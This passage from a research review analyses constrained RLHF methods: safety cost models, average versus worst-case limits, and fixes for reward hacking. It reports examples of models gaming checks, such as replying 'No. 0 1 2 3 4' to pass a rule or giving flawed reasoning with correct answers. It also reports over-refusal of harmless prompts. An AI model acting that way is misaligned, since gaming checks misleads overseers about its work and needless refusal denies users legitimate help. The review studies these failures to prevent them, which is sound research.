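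The guarantees also cover only the kinds of failure that 𝒯 represents. If one requirement in 10,000 detects a particular exploit, a sample of 3,506 has a 70% chance of containing no such requirement. If the losses come from a reward model, a model that exploits the reward model's errors can also pass fresh requirements, because the same errors affect the test. Requirements that measure failure in independent ways would offer more protection.

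Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a training method that repeatedly increases the weight on violated requirements, much like multipliers. It assumes that one model can meet every requirement by some margin, so unattainable thresholds remain a problem. For 100 requirements, a usable margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their guarantee requires training about 24,000 models, one per round. The result is a random mixture of all these models, and individual models may violate requirements that the mixture meets on average. The paper reports no experiments and leaves open how many training requirements a model needs before it can be expected to meet new ones.

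## What happens when a learned harm score is the constraint?

Limiting a learned harm score has made language models safer, as measured by people, other models and the score itself. But a limit on the average score is a weak requirement. Most later methods change how training applies the limit, and only one of those covered here replaces the harm score.

These experiments come closer to testing a floor than those of Moskovitz and colleagues, because the objective conflicts with the constraint. The objective is a learned reward for helpfulness, and a detailed answer to a dangerous request can score highly on it.

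### Separate scores for help and harm

The standard method comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or harmful, checking 14 categories such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

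The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harm comparisons and the safety labels train a cost model, C. For each pair, its loss is

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁·C₁) − log σ(s₂·C₂),

where response 1 is the more harmful of the two, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, which fixes the zero point that comparisons alone leave arbitrary. A cost of 0 means a predicted 50% chance of a harmful label, and a cost of 2 means 88%.

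Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Since reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, they limited the average instead:

maximize average helpfulness subject to average C + d ≤ 0.

A larger d demands a lower average cost. The multiplier λ follows

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average C + d),

where α is the step size and the average is a moving one. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive. Training gives helpfulness a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), alongside a KL penalty.

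### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round, they collected responses from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, and trained new reward and cost models before training the policy again. From the second round, researchers also wrote prompts that targeted the latest model's weaknesses.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's after three rounds. These figures measure safety as people judged it, not just the learned cost. Ratings from people's direct comparisons of the models' responses imply that the final model would beat Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. GPT-4's ratings imply 80% and 82%, respectively.

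Fresh labels could correct errors in the cost model that the policy had begun to exploit, so the final result doesn't test how well a frozen cost model works under optimization. The study doesn't measure how much this relabelling contributed to the result. The cost models classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two.

### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also compared the constraint with a penalty, using the same reward and cost models. They trained policies to maximize R − ν·C, where R is the learned helpfulness reward, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each policy's responses with Alpaca-7B's.

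Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. The two middle weights, 1 and 2, gave a better balance but did worse than the constraint. The human ratings cover only the three rounds of training, so this comparison relies on GPT-4's judgments alone, though GPT-4 was independent of the cost model.

In theory, some fixed weight should do as well as the constraint, and it may lie between the weights tested. Alternatively, a multiplier that changes during training may produce a better policy when training stops early.

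In a later experiment, a fixed weighting of the learned reward and cost produced a policy that met the limit almost exactly. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, used the weighted combination to relabel preference pairs, then trained on those pairs without reinforcement learning. The table compares two of their policies with the first-round Safe RLHF model, for a cost limit of 0.

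| Policy | Average learned reward | Average learned cost | Spread of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, round 1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Fixed weight of 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

The policy trained with the lower weight achieved far more reward while staying within the limit. But Liu and colleagues started from a newer model, Llama-2-7B, so the table is not a fair comparison of training methods. They also reported only learned scores, so it is unclear whether an independent evaluation would find any of these policies safer.

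### Very safe answers can offset harmful ones

The last row also shows that a policy can meet a constraint on average cost and still produce many responses that the cost model would classify as harmful. If the costs are roughly normal and the spread is a standard deviation, about 49% of that policy's responses have a cost above 0, the model's threshold for harm.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0. Yet on the Safe RLHF scale, a cost of 5 means a predicted 99% chance of a harmful label. Lowering the first response's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its predicted chance of harm by less than one percentage point, but it offsets a five-point increase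 in another response's cost.

The RePO method replaces C with max(0, C), so that safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. The average of max(0, C) is zero only if every response meets the limit. The penalty on shortfalls in the four-response example works the same way.

In practice, RePO acts more like a growing penalty than a true constraint on each response. The penalty weight λ rises by an amount proportional to the average of max(0, C), so it can never fall. Peng and colleagues also cap λ. With a finite weight and a KL term, the trained policy still gives some probability to any harmful response that the starting policy can produce.

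One test started with a model whose average cost already met the limit, although the learned cost rated nearly half its responses unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, while RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses. This is good evidence that safe responses offset unsafe ones under an average constraint, and that removing the credit for safe responses prevents this, at least as the cost model measures harm.

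They also compared finished models, including SACPO, a method that trains on preference pairs for safety and helpfulness in turn. These are the results for Alpaca-7B:

| Method | Average learned cost | Safe by learned cost | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

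RePO came first on both measures of safety, and its average helpfulness reward also rose slightly. When Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4 judged 68.6% of RePO's responses safe, compared with 45.9% for Safe RLHF.

The last two columns use largely different prompts, so the gap between them is not clear evidence of exploitation of the cost model. The learned cost scored responses to test prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, while GPT-4 mostly judged responses to prompts from other safety datasets. Even the untrained model's safe share was 20 points lower in GPT-4's column. Still, Safe RLHF ranks above SACPO by the learned cost but below it by GPT-4's judgement, so a ranking by learned cost may not carry over to new prompts and another judge.

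Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the max(0, C) term alone, but RePO's weight also never falls, so RePO may simply penalize cost more heavily. On Llama3.2-3B, its average cost was −12.43, versus −6.92 for Safe RLHF. A cleaner test of compensation would have given Safe RLHF a lower cost limit so that the two averages matched.

### A limit that holds on new prompts

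An average harm score measured during training may be too optimistic, because the policy has adapted to the training prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) addresses this by tightening the constraint during training and testing the policy afterwards.

During training, the constraint is

average C + K·(standard deviation of C) ≤ τ,

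where τ is the cost limit and K depends on the sample sizes and the required confidence. After training, the policy answers m held-out prompts. A t-test then gives an upper bound on its average cost:

U = average C + t·(standard deviation of C)/√m.

Here t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large m. If U is at most τ, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns no solution, and developers can keep the old model. If the sample average is normally distributed, the chance of returning a policy that breaks the limit is at most 10%.

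Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the limit τ set to 0, and none returned a policy that broke the limit. This fits the guarantee, but every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a candidate that breaks the limit. The researchers also trained one policy per method at each of five limits. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the high-confidence method met −9 and −12.

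The method also did better than Safe RLHF when GPT-4, as an independent judge, compared their responses to 100 unseen prompts. Both methods used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The high-confidence policy won 46 comparisons on harmlessness, lost 29 and tied 25. On helpfulness it won 55 and lost 30. The harmlessness result is borderline for a sample this small.

The stricter training constraint may explain much of the improvement. K is the sum of 4t/√B, where B is the number of responses in a training batch, and 2t/√m, where m is the size of the held-out set. With B = 64 and m = 4,000, for example, K is about 0.69. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the average cost must be about 7 points below the stated limit. Safe RLHF with a limit of −7 might have achieved similar results.

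The statistical guarantee covers sampling error only. With a standard deviation of 10 and 4,000 held-out prompts, the t-test adds a margin of 0.2 points. More prompts would shrink that margin but wouldn't reduce the cost model's errors. If the cost model underrates the policy's harm by 3 points on average, the held-out test repeats that error, and the policy can pass while its true average harm is almost 3 points over the limit. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that the guarantee assumes prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in training. It therefore doesn't cover users who learn to phrase harmful requests in new ways.

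The limit is also harder to interpret than in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues left out the two label terms of the cost model's loss, so a cost of 0 need not mark the boundary between safe and harmful responses. Even high confidence that a policy's average cost is at most 0 therefore does not imply that its typical response is safe.

### The worst responses

Even a policy that is certain to meet a limit on average harm can cause rare, severe harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, therefore introduces RAD, a method that compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with that of the starting policy.

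Suppose we sort each policy's responses by cost. Q(q) is the cost at position q, so Q(0.5) is the median and Q(0.99) is the cost that only 1% of responses exceed. The trained policy is better in the strongest sense, known as first-order stochastic dominance, if its Q(q) is no higher than the starting policy's at any position. RAD requires

∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_start(q) − Q_trained(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where the weights w(q) average 1 and κ is the required improvement. Developers can put more weight on high positions to focus on the worst responses. One common choice, CVaR, counts only a fixed share at the top, such as the worst 10%.

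This requirement is weaker than dominance, because the maximum counts every position where the trained policy is worse as zero. Suppose the starting policy's responses all have a cost of 0, while half of the trained policy's have a cost of −20 and half have a cost of 20. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.5 × 20 = 10, which meets κ = 10. But the average cost is still 0, so a constraint requiring an average of −10 or lower would reject this policy. Any policy that lowers the average by κ also meets the equal-weight requirement, so this version of the method is looser than an average constraint, although the method was meant to be stricter.

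Weighting the worst 10% of responses (CVaR) would reject that policy, but the same problem remains within that 10%. If the worst 5% of responses have a harm score of 100 and all others have a score of −20, CVaR also improves by 10. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the positions where the policy gets worse disappear, which they say typically happens as training converges.

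They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model three times with each of seven weightings. The starting model's average cost was about 0, so they used κ = 10 for RAD and a limit of −10 for Safe RLHF. The learned cost classified 55% of the starting model's responses and 93% of Safe RLHF's as safe. As an independent test, they had GPT-4o-mini compare responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

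| RAD weighting | Safe by learned cost | Judged less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | Judged more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Near one position (VaR) | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst tail only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
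| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

Five weightings beat Safe RLHF by 4 to 10 percentage points in the independent comparison, and two performed about as well. Many of these margins are within the variation between training runs. The equal weighting gave no improvement, which fits the argument that the weights matter more than the comparison of distributions.

The methods again rank differently on the two measures. VaR had the lowest share of safe responses according to the learned cost but the third-best margin on HarmBench, while CVaR had the highest safe share but the fifth-best margin. The HarmBench results are also relative, so they don't measure what share of any model's responses was safe.

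CVaR's average learned cost was somewhat higher than Safe RLHF's, but its worst responses, the ones CVaR targets, had lower learned costs. If the cost model gives a severely harmful response a low cost, however, that response never appears in the tail, so no weighting of the tail can penalize it.

### A cost model that reacts to wording

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cost model responds more to words such as "dangerous" or "unethical" than to meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how a character in a novel could pick a lock, and the response recommends calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model rated this harmless answer unsafe.

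They also argue that the loss is flawed because comparisons outnumber labels. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so a safe response could end up with a positive cost because it is slightly worse than another safe one. But their calculation counts each label only once, while the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes label terms for both responses in every comparison. With that loss, the safe response in their example would end up with a cost of −0.45 instead of 0.1, which correctly classifies it as safe.

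The replacement is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people labelled safe or unsafe, including harmless ones with alarming words. It outputs a harm score between 0 and 1. This range also limits how much safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average, because no score can be negative. If the average score is at most 0.1, at most 20% of responses can score 0.5 or more.

To compare the cost models, Pandit and colleagues generated responses to 1,000 prompts with each policy, then asked people to check them.

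| Responses from | Cost model | Rated safe by cost model | Of these, safe according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 (91%) |
| Safe RLHF | New classifier | 786 | 714 (91%) |
| New policy | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 (94%) |
| New policy | New classifier | 898 | 842 (94%) |

The new classifier recognized far more of the safe responses, but when either model rated a response safe, people agreed about equally often. Since a policy can exploit a constraint only through harmful responses that pass it, the new classifier offers no better protection against exploitation by this measure. Its main advantage is that it flags fewer safe responses as harmful, which should make the policy less likely to refuse harmless requests.

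The low count of 94 is also hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' finding that a released Safe RLHF cost model rated 90.6% of Safe RLHF's responses safe. Harder prompts, or a different scale or cut-off for the scores, may explain part of the difference.

Evidence also conflicts on whether a classifier makes a better training signal. When Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less. The two studies used different data and different outputs, so neither is conclusive.

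### Back to a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues also dropped the changing multiplier, which they consider unstable. They maximize

average R − λ·max(0, average C − b),

with a fixed λ and a cost limit b. Unlike RePO, this applies the maximum after averaging, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones.

Unlike in Dai and colleagues' comparison, a fixed weight λ here penalizes the policy only when it exceeds the limit. Exceeding the limit by a small amount δ raises reward by at most λ*·δ, where λ* is the matching multiplier, and incurs a penalty of λ·δ. Any λ above λ* therefore gives the constrained solution, so developers don't have to find the exact value. They could also estimate λ* before training, as Huang and colleagues did. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to steer a frozen model.

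The "certifiable" part is a theorem for cases where λ* is unknown. If rewards lie between −M and M, and λ is at least 2M/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. (The paper gives M/ε, but its proof assumes that the constrained policy's average reward isn't negative.) With M = 10, guaranteeing ε = 0.1 requires a λ of at least 200. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment, without using M. Like the high-confidence test, the theorem limits the learned cost but doesn't cover the classifier's errors.

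The evidence that a fixed penalty weight works better than a changing one is weak, because the fixed weight was 30 while the changing weight stayed between 3 and 10. The comparison mainly shows that a stronger penalty has a stronger effect. The fixed weight brought every response within the learned safety limit, though it also penalized borderline responses heavily. The changing weight left many responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) over the limit.

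On 1,172 prompts, people preferred the full method's responses for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. For helpfulness, the counts were 602 and 503. The advantage was larger on 120 new jailbreaks, where the full method gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, those responses were judged by the same classifier used to train the policy, so the result may partly reflect what the classifier misses. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together and left separating their effects to future work, so the human preferences don't show whether returning to a fixed penalty helped.

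## What happens when a strong task reward meets a learned check in language models?

A learned check can protect quality against a strong task reward, depending on how developers use it. In two controlled comparisons, adding a learned score to a checkable reward with a fixed weight gave worse results than the checkable reward alone, while using the same score as a filter or an acceptable range gave better results. Neither a filter nor a range is a constraint with a changing multiplier, and the one study below that uses such a constraint has no checkable task reward.

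### Why checkable rewards push so hard

A checkable reward comes from a program instead of a model of human preferences. The program might run tests on code, compare an answer with a known solution or count the words in a reply. Baldo and colleagues point out that developers can train on such rewards for much longer than on preference models.

Task pressure can come from long training or from a weak KL term. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL weight of 0.001. In the exact solution to the penalized problem, one extra point of reward would make a response e^1000 times more likely relative to the others. Training stops far short of that solution, but the KL term does little to limit how far the policy moves.

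Anything the program doesn't measure can then get worse without lowering the reward. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and had Claude check the reasoning. About 26% of the responses with a correct answer contained a flaw. One such response would get full reward from an answer check because it gave the right number of weighings needed to find a counterfeit coin. But its first step weighed coins of 1 and 2 grams against coins of 3 and 5 grams, which wouldn't balance even if all the coins were genuine.

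Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when such errors cause a decline. If a program accepts a share p of responses, and a share q of those are wrong, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). It changes at the rate

(1 − q)·(rate of change of p) − p·(rate of change of q).

The reward is p, so it can rise while correctness falls. For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, accepted correct responses fall from 45% to 42% of all responses.

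A monitor can't detect this decline from the program's own verdicts, because training produces the same record whether the accepted responses are right or wrong. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based on the record alone, including regularization such as a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sacrificing correct responses.

A preference model or a judge can supply some of the missing information because it captures qualities that are hard to write down as rules. Programs can also help where learned rewards fail. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) added programs to Meta's preference training because reward models often gave high scores to wrong answers in mathematics and code.

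### Passing the rules without answering the question

Yoon and colleagues study prompts that combine a request with rules a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Researchers in this area call these rules "constraints", but in training they serve as the task reward.

A model can follow every rule and barely answer the request. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check. Three language-model judges gave this reply an average of 2.0 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.3 for the model's answer to the same request without the rule. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 models compared before and after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, the later version followed more rules and gave worse answers, although its training had also covered other tasks.

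To test the effect directly, Yoon and colleagues trained models in five configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on the rule reward alone. The average share of test prompts on which the model followed the rules rose from 27% to 45%, while average quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had passed the rules before training, so the difficulty of following a rule for the first time might explain only some of the loss.

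A stronger KL term prevented the decline in quality only by preventing nearly all of the learning. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model without reasoning, a KL weight of 0.05 kept quality at its starting level of 3.98, but the rule score rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

Researchers had already tried adding a second signal. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) mixed the rule checks with a preference model's score. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) argues that such mixtures trade off rule-following against general ability, and instead checks whether a response serves the user's intent. *STAIF* (2026) separates training on preferences from training on checkable rules. Comparing these methods as a whole can't isolate the effect of a threshold.

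### One score, four uses

Yoon and colleagues' own method allows a cleaner test. Their second signal is the average log-probability per token that the starting policy gives a response when it sees the request without the rules. A reply like "No. 0 1 2 3 4," should score low because it is an unlikely answer to a request for an explanation. The score comes from a language model but not from human judgements of responses, so it is a learned reward only in a loose sense.

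Before training, the researchers sample two reference responses for each prompt from the starting policy. One answers the request with the rules, and the other answers the request alone. Their log-probabilities usually mark the lower and upper ends of an acceptable range. The reward then depends on where a new response falls:

- below the range, it earns the ordinary rule reward, which is the share of rules it follows
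- within the range, it earns the rule reward plus a bonus of 0.1, provided it follows at least one rule
- above the range, it earns nothing

The researchers compared this range with three other uses of the same score. The first has only the lower limit, and the second has only the upper limit. The third converts the score to a probability, multiplies it by 0.1, and adds it to the reward. The table shows the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

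| Training reward | Rule score | Quality (out of 10) | Log-probability per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Rules only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Rules plus weighted score | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Rules with upper limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| Rules with lower limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Rules with both limits | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

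The weighted score led to ordinary overoptimization, with the highest log-probability and the lowest quality, because the model learned to write long, repetitive text that is easy to predict. The upper limit alone didn't help because the rule reward pushes the score down. The lower limit recovered most of the lost quality, although the score still rose above its starting level.

These results favour thresholds over a weighted sum using the same scoring model, but the comparison included only one weight, and a different one might have worked better. The lower limit is also a weak constraint. A response below it keeps its whole rule reward and misses only a small bonus, whereas a response above the upper limit loses its entire reward. The bonus may still have more influence than its size suggests, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses. If every response in a group follows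 all the rules and none exceeds the upper limit, their rewards differ only by the bonus. This would help to explain why bonuses from 0.001 to 1.0 all preserved quality.

Preserving quality also limited the improvement in rule scores. Across the five configurations, the method with both limits raised the average rule score to 35%, a gain less than half as large as that from training on rules alone, while quality was 4.59. The trade-off looks worthwhile on three benchmarks that also grade the content of answers, where the method beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons and training on rules alone beat them in 14.

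Yoon and colleagues also tried a more conventional learned check. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored each response, and responses that scored above the judge's average earned the bonus. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained this way reached a quality score of 5.43 and a rule score of 26.9%, compared with 5.23 and 29.8% for the log-probability range. The judge used the same grading instructions as the evaluation, which may have raised the quality score. The comparison is also weak evidence about which formulation is better, because both the learned signal and the shape of the reward changed.

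### A filter instead of a bonus

Ye and colleagues also make a comparison using a fixed learned model. The task reward checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, and the learned check is a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning.

One method adds the average step score to the answer reward with a weight of 0.8. The other uses the step scores only to choose training examples:

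1. Generate more responses to each problem than training needs.
2. Separate correct answers from incorrect ones.
3. Keep the correct answers with the highest average step scores, and a random selection of incorrect answers, balancing the two groups as far as possible.
4. Train on these responses with the answer check as the only reward.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

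| Starting model | Answer check only | Step score added | Step score as filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

Models trained on the sum wrote longer responses with repetitive steps, which raised their average step score. Under the filter, a wrong answer gets no credit for steps that look good. The filter still favours correct answers whose reasoning the process model scores too highly, but the benefit is limited because the step score is never added to the reward.

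With a smaller process model, the 7-billion-parameter policy still did better with the filter (51.0%) than with the sum (47.5%). The weight of 0.8 came from an earlier paper, so a lower weight might have done less damage.

The task reward already measures accuracy, so reasoning is the more relevant test of quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flawed reasoning in 8% of the correct answers after training on the answer check alone and in 6% with the filter. The improvement is small, and ordinary training had already removed much of the original problem. The filter also needs extra computation to generate the responses it discards, although Ye and colleagues also report larger gains at equal computation.

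This kind of filter resembles a per-response constraint, but its threshold is relative, so developers don't have to choose a score that means the same thing for every problem. It also keeps the best available correct answers even if none is good enough.

### Removing, penalizing or capping the suspect part

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares more formulations on a single problem, which is to repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a reward model. It assumes access only to responses from that policy and from the model as it was before preference training.

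The first step is to reconstruct a reward that explains how the policy changed. A network sees one response from the trained policy and four from the earlier model, and learns to give the trained policy's response the highest score. If R is the score, training makes this probability as large as possible:

e^R(trained response) / [sum of e^R over all five responses].

In tests where the researchers knew the original reward model, its scores and the reconstructed ones had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89.

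Next, a sparse autoencoder splits each score into parts. This is a network that describes another network's internal activity using many features, only a few of them active at once. The reconstructed score becomes

R = constant + Σ ωᵢ·fᵢ,

where fᵢ is the activity of feature i and ωᵢ is its fixed effect on the score.

To identify the suspect features, the researchers need examples of responses already known to exploit the reward model. They suggest that 100 to 500 can be enough. For each feature, they calculate

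z = (average contribution on these examples − usual average) / usual standard deviation.

A feature counts as suspect if it raises the score on the known exploits and z is above 2. In a test with overlong answers, this procedure found 22 features, linked to habits such as restating points and adding needless caveats. In a test with excessive refusals, it found 19, linked to refusal templates, hedging and stock safety phrases.

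The suspect features' contributions form the suspect part of the reward, and the rest is the clean part. Beigi and colleagues then try four repairs:

- **Removal:** maximize the clean part alone.
- **Penalty:** maximize the clean part minus a fixed multiple η of the suspect part.
- **Constraint:** maximize the clean part while a changing multiplier keeps the average suspect part below a limit, typically 10% to 20% of its original level.
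- **Training on clean outputs:** sample 16 responses to each prompt and pick the one with the best clean score minus suspect score. If its suspect part is small enough, use it as an example for ordinary supervised training.

The first three use PPO with a KL term that keeps the new policy close to the exploited one. The table gives the results in three settings. A known reward model serves as the true reward. The next two columns concern overlong answers, and the last two concern refusals.

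| Method | True reward | Longer and worse than alternatives | Win rate at equal length | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PPO | 3.52 | 42% | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 3.78 | 35% | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Removal | 4.21 | 21% | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalty | 4.38 | 16% | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Constraint | 4.35 | 15% | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
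| Training on clean outputs | 4.12 | 24% | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

The penalty and the constraint performed almost identically, as they should in theory if the fixed penalty is close to the value at which the multiplier settles. Removal, the penalty and the constraint use the same reconstructed reward and PPO settings, so comparing them isolates the effect of the formulation. Training on clean outputs uses the same reward but a different training method. It had the best win rate at equal length, although Beigi and colleagues rank it last overall. It took 5 to 10 GPU-hours instead of 20 to 50.

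Identifying the suspect part apparently mattered more than choosing between a penalty and a constraint. Removing it raised the true reward by 0.69, and penalizing it added another 0.17. Some of the 0.69 gain may come from replacing the original reward with the reconstructed one. The penalty probably helped because the KL term pulls the policy towards its earlier behaviors, so removing the reward for them isn't enough to eliminate them.

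The results also show that a limit on the original learned reward could not have distinguished between the four repaired policies. All four had a learned reward of about 4.8, compared with about 5.4 for the exploited policy, even though their true rewards ranged from 4.12 to 4.38. The researchers report the gap between the learned and true rewards, so these learned rewards were calculated by adding that gap to the true reward.

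The constraint limits an average, although the researchers call it "hard". A suspect feature can only add to the score, so no response can build up a large surplus of good behaviour to offset exploitation in other responses. This makes the constraint less vulnerable to offsetting than the average cost limit in Safe RLHF.

This experiment doesn't include strong task pressure. The clean part is also a learned reward, and it can contain exploits missing from the researchers' examples. If passing tests also earned reward, training could favour those exploits while the measured suspect part stayed below its limit, much as the average error grew in the Gaussian model while the constraint was satisfied.

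### Judges that decide which responses earn reward

Meta's constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, reverses the usual roles. The learned reward is the objective, and a set of checks decides which responses can earn it. If ȳ is a baseline response to the same prompt, the reward for response y in one version of the method is

σ( r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ) ) if y passes every check, and 0 otherwise.

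The sigmoid σ keeps the learned reward between 0 and 1, as in Fu and colleagues' later method. The checks depend on the task. Programs run tests on code, compare mathematics answers with known solutions and check that responses follow format rules. Language models judge whether a response is unsafe, contradicts known facts or refuses a harmless request.

Under this rule, a passing response always earns more than a failing one. A weighted sum with enough weight on the tests would also do that, but it would still reward failing code for looking good. If every attempt at a problem failed, the sum would train the policy on the learned reward alone. CGPO's rule gives all of those attempts zero, so the policy gains nothing by making failing code more convincing.

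The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five kinds of task for 600 steps. The table compares CGPO with PPO on two coding benchmarks, with and without four worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | CGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, no examples | 51% | 0.2% | 63% |
| MBPP, four examples | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15% | 0.6% | 76% |
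| HumanEval, four examples | 70% | 66% | 71% |

The PPO model's performance collapsed only on prompts without examples. With four worked examples it could evidently still write working code, so it hadn't lost its general coding ability. Training had probably changed how it presented its answers. The failure is still serious for users because they rarely supply four examples.

The comparison also varies the learned reward, because PPO used one reward model trained on all the preference data, while CGPO used three specialized ones with rescaled scores. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained CGPO without judges, keeping everything else the same. Coding scores on prompts without examples began to fall after about 180 steps, as they had with PPO. This is good evidence that the judges prevented the collapse. But removing the judges also removes all the information from the tests, so the experiment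 doesn't show whether using the test result as a gate works better than adding it to the reward.

The gates didn't improve every result. This version of CGPO refused fewer harmless prompts than PPO (4% versus 12%), but it violated the safety standard on more adversarial prompts (5% versus 3%).

### Penalties that need renewing

Baldo and colleagues also keep a preference model as the objective, but they surround it with penalties written during training. Their method, Dynalize, uses the reward

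r(x, y) − 0.5·(number of active penalties that y triggers).

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one penalty to a list of penalties. A smaller model then checks every training response against the whole list. A penalty expires when none of the sampled responses trigger it.

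The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks that no program can check. A mental-health conversation benchmark measured counselling quality, and a creative-writing benchmark measured story quality.

| Task | Reward model only: best | Reward model only: final | With penalties: best | With penalties: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

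The penalties raised both the best and final scores, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would not have done as well. Late in training, the learned reward was lower with penalties than without them (0.92 versus 1.00 for counselling and 10.93 versus 12.19 for writing).

The habits were often harmless in a single response, so they would be hard to catch with a per-response threshold. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

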